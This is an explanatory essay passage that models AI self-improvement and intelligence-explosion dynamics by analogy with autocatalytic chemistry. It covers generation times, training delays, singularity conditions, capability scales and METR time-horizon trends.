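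Forethought's three scenarios for AI differ in much the same way. In the "bumpy" one, software improves rapidly but slows after about a thousandfold gain, and growth later comes from chips and factories, slowly at first. In the "rapid" one, software improves at least a millionfold, which shortens the delays in the other loops before the slowdown becomes noticeable. In the "gradual" one, progress begins at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and accelerates only when AI can build the factories too. A forecaster who saw progress slow in the bumpy scenario could easily mistake the end of one loop for the end of the whole process.

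Delays reduce the growth rate even when nothing runs out. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. The factories that open today are the ones that a smaller robot workforce began earlier. If the supply depends on how much product there was τ years ago, the long-run growth rate r satisfies

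r = s e^(−rτ)

Suppose the number of robots would double every year if they could build factories instantly. A one-year construction delay would lengthen the doubling time to about 19 months, and a two-year delay to two years.

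## How does the time between AI generations limit growth?

A construction delay slows exponential growth but leaves it exponential. Delays matter much more for growth that would otherwise reach infinity in a finite time, called a finite-time singularity. If there is a minimum time before a better AI system can help produce its successor, the singularity can't happen, however strong the feedback is. The important quantity is the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the better one it helps produce.

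### Many molecules, few models

In rate equations such as dX/dt = kSX, growth is perfectly smooth. This is almost exactly right for a reaction in a flask. In a litre of the solution from the first example, about 10¹⁹ molecules react in the first minute. Each reacts at a random time, but the randomness averages out because there are so many molecules and their reactions aren't synchronized.

AI development has far fewer steps, and the main ones are slow. Forethought estimates that a training run takes three months. At that rate, a company that trained one model after another would finish only about a dozen in three years.

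Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how the date of a singularity changes when progress comes in separate steps. In their model, each improvement multiplies AI's efficiency by the same factor and arrives after a random wait, and the average wait gets shorter as efficiency rises. For illustration, they used an exponent of 1.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. With these values, the equation for smooth progress gives a singularity after 16.7 months.

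| Each improvement multiplies efficiency by | Average time to singularity (months) | 90% range (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | Practically zero |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

The smooth equation is a good approximation when there are many small improvements, but when there are only a few large ones, it gives a single date for something that could happen at almost any time over several years.

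Large steps also leave less time for a warning. Suppose an observer knows the initial pace and how much each improvement would speed up the next, and wants to tell acceleration from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs to see 130 of them, and on average ten months then remain before the singularity. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs to see only nine, but less than two months then remain.

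Progress in steps doesn't prevent a singularity in this model, because the waits shrink towards zero. A real training run has a minimum length.

### Why finite steps don't add up to infinity

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord replaces the smooth equation dA/dt = f(A) with one that counts trips round the loop:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Each round of improvement adds a finite amount to the AI's capability, however large, so capability is still finite after any finite number of rounds. If every round takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, so there can be no singularity, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time.

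The difference is clearest with second-order growth, dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1. In the stepwise versions below, A stays constant during each round, then increases at the end by A² times the length of the round.

| Time | Smooth growth | Rounds of 0.1 | Rounds of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 1 | Infinite | 6.1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | – | 16,000 | 2 |
| 2 | – | More than 10¹⁰³ | 6 |

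With the longer rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A never becomes infinite in either stepwise version. But with rounds of 0.1, this makes little practical difference, because A passes every plausible physical limit soon after the date when it becomes infinite in the smooth equation.

A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. If Tₙ is the length of the nth round, Ord's singularity theorem gives two conditions, and growth reaches infinity in finite time only if both hold:

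- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the rounds instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many fit before any given date.

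Larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord gives the example of a loop whose nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, but which never reaches a singularity. A second loop adds only 1/n to A in its nth round but does reach a singularity, because each round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01.

This contrast shows that a singularity can matter little in practice. Starting from A = 1, the first loop passes 10⁶¹⁹ after four rounds, which take just over two units of time. The second reaches infinity after about 100.6 units, but by time 90 A has grown by only about 225. The theorem classifies growth by what happens at infinity, but an AI company would run into some limit long before that.

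Second-order autocatalysis also depends on a shrinking generation time. If dX/dt = kX², the average molecule waits 1/(kX) before it makes a copy, because it has to meet another molecule of the product. As product accumulates, this wait shrinks towards zero. The equation therefore holds only if copying itself takes no time.

### Solomonoff's example

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an intelligence explosion driven by faster computers in the 1980s. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers do the work that keeps computing speeds doubling. Each doubling makes the researchers themselves twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first takes two years, the total is

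2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After three years and nine months, computers are only 16 times as fast as at the start. The infinitely many remaining doublings all have to happen in the last three months. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. People or machines would have to design, manufacture and install new chips for each doubling, so the example fails well before the end of year four.

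*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses smooth equations in which spending on AI matters too. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years with human researchers, and AI researchers speed this up in proportion to their number. The equations combine into one of order 2. If the yearly budget could buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community at the starting price, the "infinity point" comes after 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that budget, it comes after 21.5 years. Solomonoff warned that infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He expected at least hundredfold growth in the 11 years a middling budget would take to reach the infinity point.

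Suppose now that a doubling in the simplified example can never take less than a month, or less than six months.

| Years | No minimum | One-month minimum | Six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | Infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | – | 260,000 | 64 |
| 6 | – | 1.1 billion | 256 |

Once the generation time reaches its minimum, speed doubles at regular intervals, so growth is exponential. Capability also grows exponentially in any loop that multiplies it by a constant factor each round. If each round adds a constant amount instead, growth is linear.

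The minimum time between generations rules out a singularity in both cases, but it still greatly affects growth. After six years, the two versions differ by a factor of about four million.

### Growth between exponential and singular

Between exponential growth and a singularity lies the equation mentioned earlier, dA/dt = A log A, which outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. To solve it, let B = log A. Then dB/dt = B, so the logarithm of A grows exponentially and

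A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

Unlike an exponential, which doubles at regular intervals, this curve squares its value every 0.69 units of time. It goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

A smooth growth law dA/dt = f(A) leads to a singularity if and only if the total time taken by all the small gains, which is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity, is finite. For f(A) = A², the total is 1/A₀, so A reaches infinity after that much time. For f(A) = A log A, the integral grows extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes the total finite.

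Only a narrow range of smooth equations therefore produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. In the stepwise model with a minimum generation time, this growth occurs whenever the gain per round rises more than proportionally with A. Ord concludes that we should expect it by default from a strong feedback loop.

Forecasters therefore can't recognise a singularity from rising growth rates or shrinking doubling times alone. If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite. In the example with rounds of 1, the doubling time shrinks even though every round takes the same time, because the step from 42 to 1,806 contains more than five doublings and later steps contain more.

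### How a delay limits amplification

The stepwise model treats everyone as waiting for the same round to finish. Delay equations are more realistic for a company with many projects, because progress is smooth but depends on how good AI was some time ago. Li and colleagues studied such an equation, in which the AI researchers working today are the ones that existed D months ago:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) × [A(t − D)]^λ

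Over any period of length D, the delayed term is already known and finite, and the other exponent, 1 − β, is below 1, so A can't become infinite during that period. The same argument applies to each later period, so any fixed delay removes the singularity, whatever the return to research, λ/β. If the return is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by λ/β every D months. With the values from the earlier example and a three-month delay, A is squared about every 6.4 months.

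Burtsev reaches the same limit from a different starting point. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a small unexpected gain grows at a rate g if the reproduction number R is above 1. With τ as the delay before an improvement raises research productivity, v as the pace of progress and σ as the rate at which research gets harder, the equation for g is

1 + g/(vσ) = R e^(−gτ)

The left side is larger than 1, so e^(gτ) has to be smaller than R, and

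g < (ln R)/τ

A gain on Burtsev's logarithmic scale can therefore grow at most R-fold per cycle. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the growth rate is limited to 0.81 a year, which means growing 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year.

Adding researchers or chips raises v, which brings the growth rate closer to the limit but never past it. Suppose capability rises by two units a year and σ is 0.5. With no delay, the gain would grow at a rate of 0.5 a year, and ten times as much research would raise this to 5. With a six-month delay, the rate is 0.29, and ten times as much research raises it only to 0.68. Halving the delay doubles the limit, from 0.81 to 1.62.

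These limits apply to how fast a lead in log capability grows, so capability itself can still grow enormously. Burtsev chose six months as a plausible delay, not a measured one.

### The phases of an intelligence explosion

If generation times fall to a minimum and capability later reaches a ceiling, growth passes through several stages. Ord distinguishes four:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
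2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

In the simple autocatalytic flask, the percentage growth rate is highest at the start and falls from then on. Ord's growth rate is steady, rises, becomes steady again and only then falls. To imitate this, a chemist could start with a cool flask and warm it during the reaction, which would increase the rate constant k while most of the pool remained. Some reactions warm themselves by giving off heat. Even then, k has a maximum because molecules can't react faster than they diffuse towards one another.

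An example shows how long the phases might last. Suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. If this pattern continued without limit, it would lead to a singularity after ten years. But if no round can take less than a month, the acceleration lasts for 24 rounds, or 9.2 years, and capability is then 17 million times its starting level. The model that predicts a singularity would therefore have been accurate for the first 9.2 of the ten years.

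The third phase happens only if the ceiling is high enough. Forethought's rough estimate of the ceiling for software is about 10¹² times the starting level, which would leave room for another 16 monthly doublings. If the ceiling were 1,000 times the starting level, progress would level off after about six and a half years, when each round still took more than four months, so growth would go straight from acceleration to saturation.

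Growth could therefore stop accelerating for two reasons. The generation time may have stopped falling, in which case exponential growth might continue for a long time, or the ceiling may be close, in which case growth is about to slow down. In an ordinary autocatalytic reaction, the percentage growth rate falls only because the pool is shrinking, so there is no such ambiguity.

### Can training keep getting shorter?

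Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, but gives no estimate of the minimum. Training time is the most obvious part of a generation time. Companies normally use better algorithms to train a more capable model in the same time, but they could instead train an equally capable model in less time.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this trade-off would slow acceleration. Suppose that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled. A sixth doubling would also halve the training time, so acceleration would take about 20% longer but wouldn't stop. In a more explosive case, where one doubling of efficiency doubles the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two doublings, a much larger proportional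 increase.

The cost is greater if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. A simple simulation, in which software initially improves about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025, gives these times to a singularity:

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day initial training run | 100-day initial training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |
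| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |

The simulation still ends in a singularity because it retrains the AI continuously and sets no minimum time for a round of retraining. It is therefore better evidence of how much retraining slows the early part of an explosion than of how the explosion would end.

Two of Forethought's estimates together give a rough minimum for the length of a round. A 10¹²-fold improvement in software, the estimated limit, is about 40 doublings. If one in six of those goes towards shorter training, the training time halves between six and seven times, which cuts a 100-day run to about a day. A round would therefore still take about a day, plus the time for research and testing. This assumes that the same trade-off holds throughout and that companies can spread training over their chips however short the run becomes.

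The last assumption may be wrong. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that many computations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. A large population of AI researchers also needs ways to divide up the work and combine the results.

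In Trammell's account, better technology can lower this minimum. If the ability to work in parallel improves as fast as the amount of research effort, growth accelerates as in the usual models. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and recording the team size at which extra agents stop helping.

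### Fast loops and overlapping projects

Some improvements to AI don't require a new model. Developers can change a model's scaffold (the software that gives it tools and organises its work) in seconds, and they can fine-tune a model in days. If AI agents can make these changes themselves, a cycle of self-improvement can take far less time than training a new model.

Li and colleagues note that their result doesn't cover systems in which some improvements also feed back instantly. But instant feedback can lead to a singularity only if it is strong enough to do so by itself. During any period shorter than the training delay, the contribution from new models is already fixed, so only the instant feedback can build on gains made in that period. If the exponent of that feedback is at most 1, growth can't become infinite before the next model arrives.

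Ord expects fast loops to run out of improvements quickly. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may get better for a while, but the model inside stays the same. Ord is probably right, but offers no measurements. Forethought thinks improvements after training could still permit a very fast intelligence explosion without retraining from scratch. Even a loop that soon stalls could make researchers more productive while they wait for the next model.

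Companies can also overlap their projects, much as reactions overlap in a flask. Suppose it takes six months to turn an idea into a finished model, and a company starts a new model every month. It then releases 12 models a year, but the model released in July contains ideas that researchers found in January with January's AI, so each cycle still takes six months. Overlapping makes progress smoother and lets more people and chips work at once, but growth is still limited to R-fold per cycle.

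Public release dates are therefore a poor guide to the generation time. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report the generation time, with separate figures for a model's initial training and its later training on tasks with checkable answers.

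## Is becoming more capable like becoming more concentrated?

In a flask of ester, the thousandth generation of acid molecules is identical to the first, so chemists can describe growth with a single number, the concentration. AI companies, by contrast, build each new generation of models to be better than the last. They increase both how many AI systems they can run and how capable each one is.

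### More copies or better ones

Growth in the number of systems fits the chemistry well, because copies of a model are as alike as molecules of the same substance. The efficiency equation describes growth in the number of copies, which is why Toby Ord calls the result a labour explosion in his study for Forethought.

Even so, a thousand identical researchers may be worth much less than a thousand different ones. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in a Substack note that ideas become more alike over time when everyone relies on the same or similar models. This would lower λ, the exponent for duplicated effort in Jones's equation.

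In the flask's equation, dX/dt = kSX, a better catalyst would have a higher rate constant k, but k stays the same throughout the reaction because an ester always yields the same acid. The closest chemical parallel to becoming more capable is a copying error in self-copying DNA that happens to produce a strand with a higher k. That is evolution, and describing it takes a separate equation for each variant.

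Cunningham and colleagues get around this by converting quality into quantity. In their formula, the effective number of AI researchers is

N = K × C^γ

K is the computing power that runs the researchers, and C is their capability, defined so that the Epoch index is its logarithm. Older studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so each additional point on the index is worth as much as running 16–35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one copy of it would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older model. This range is rough because it comes from combining two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

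Becoming more capable would be just like becoming more concentrated if the formula always held. The formula assumes that enough copies of a weak system can match a strong one, which is plausible when many attempts help and a program can pick out the right answer. But a thousand novices voting on each chess move would probably still lose to a grandmaster.

The formula also implies that a model one point better raises total research effort by γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI. With a return to research of 1, progress sustains its own acceleration if each point adds about 15% to research effort. Running AI would then have to take up half the research budget if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. Companies don't publish this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

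### The same progress on different scales

Chemists can measure acidity by the concentration of hydrogen ions or by pH, which falls by 1 each time that concentration rises tenfold. When the concentration grows exponentially, the pH falls in a straight line. Chemists don't argue about which description is right, because the rate law uses concentration. AI researchers can measure capability on many scales, but they have no established rate law for choosing among them.

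Ord uses chess as an example. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points of difference multiply the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. Suppose a program gains 100 points a year and always plays the same opponent, with no draws.

| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 4 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
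| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99% |

The same games show linear progress in Elo, exponential progress in the odds of winning and an S-shaped curve in the share of games won. The share of games won corresponds to X/N in the first-order flask and follows exactly the same logistic curve. The odds correspond to X/S, which also grows exponentially throughout.

Yet the program hasn't used anything up. Its share of wins levels off only because it can't exceed 100%. Many AI benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model solves, so an S-curve in benchmark scores is not evidence of a reactant pool.

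A change of scale can also change the order of autocatalysis. If A grows at a rate proportional to A^p, and someone measures B = A^m instead, the order becomes

1 + (p − 1)/m

An order of 2 becomes 1.5 if m is 2, and 1.2 if m is 5. The order stays above 1 for any positive m, but taking logarithms makes a bigger difference. If A grows exponentially, log A grows linearly, so an order of 1 becomes 0. If A squares at regular intervals, it grows faster than any exponential, but log A grows only exponentially. Whether progress is exponential, or even accelerating, therefore depends on the measure.

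These changes do not remove a finite-time singularity. If A becomes infinite on a certain date, so does log A. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too, and if one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency doesn't depend on the capability scale either. If Epoch halved the number of points between the same models, the capability elasticity would fall from 6.5 to 3.25, but each point would correspond to twice as much uplift, so the product of the two would stay the same.

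But some measures of capability aren't similar to concentration. Engineers often use the mean time between failures, which is the average time a system runs before it fails. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of hour-long tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Months | Reliability | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
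| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column follows the growth law of a second-order autocatalyst, dX/dt = kX², although the example contains no feedback. The column becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact.

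### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures, so it too could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. An AI system with an infinite horizon would perfectly complete the kinds of tasks in METR's test, however long they were. According to Ord, it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Ord also doubts that rising horizons would by themselves shorten the time between AI generations, because a horizon measures how long a task an AI can complete, not how quickly it works.

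The horizon also doesn't depend on the number of copies. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many copies could share the work. The efficiency equation and the time horizon therefore measure different kinds of growth, and doubling one needn't double the other.

The length of a task also doesn't fully determine how hard it is for AI. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian, who found the scale uneven, also note that METR had no valid human times for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

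These problems affect the horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time.

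Errors that affect some models more than others do change the measured growth rate. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected its statistics, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The choice of tasks also affects the growth rate. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

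In November 2026, METR extended the series beyond Claude Mythos Preview and added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The exponential trend still held, although the more elaborate curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to earlier data had an inflection point in June.

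### Which capabilities feed the loop?

The alcohol that forms when an ester splits doesn't speed up the reaction, but it follows the same growth curve as the acid because each ester molecule yields one molecule of acid and one of alcohol.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy uses. Only narrow capabilities contribute to the feedback loop. The ratio between the two isn't fixed, so narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones don't.

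The outcome depends on the pass-through, the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose efficiency grows with an order of 1.2, fast enough for a finite-time singularity. Suppose also that the pass-through starts at 1% and falls by about 0.3% of its current value with each 1% gain in efficiency. The percentage growth rate of broad capability then keeps falling. By the time efficiency becomes infinite, broad capability has risen only 28-fold, so the two measures aren't similar in Ord's sense.

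Cunningham and colleagues think the pass-through is probably close to constant, because scores on the Epoch index have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But the index consists of benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about abilities that benchmarks don't test well. They also think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while a shortage of suitable training data could hold back progress elsewhere.

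Recent tests support the distinction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They had leading AI agents conduct open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They also point out that most evaluations of recursive self-improvement use tasks with checkable answers.

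One round of rejected papers shows a gap but doesn't show that it is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), provides some evidence that it is growing. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

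A constant ratio would matter little for the growth curve, since it would only change the units, like measuring acid in grams instead of moles. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation from June to October. That is only four months of data, and the extrapolation relies on Epoch index scores, so errors in the conversion could explain part of the growing gap.

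The boundary between narrow and broad capabilities is also less clear than the one between alcohol and acid. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so poor judgment could slow the loop itself. Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division between the two a strong simplification. They also cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

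Narayanan accepts that AI may soon overcome its weaknesses in open-ended research, but expects people to remain a bottleneck. In this view, AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but people must still do the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to formalise. Narayanan points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code. These companies still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster.

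Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system working only to raise benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while people use them. This would ease the shortage of training data that may be holding back broad capabilities. Broad capability could then catch up quickly after lagging for years, whereas no amount of acid can make an ester molecule yield more than one molecule of alcohol.
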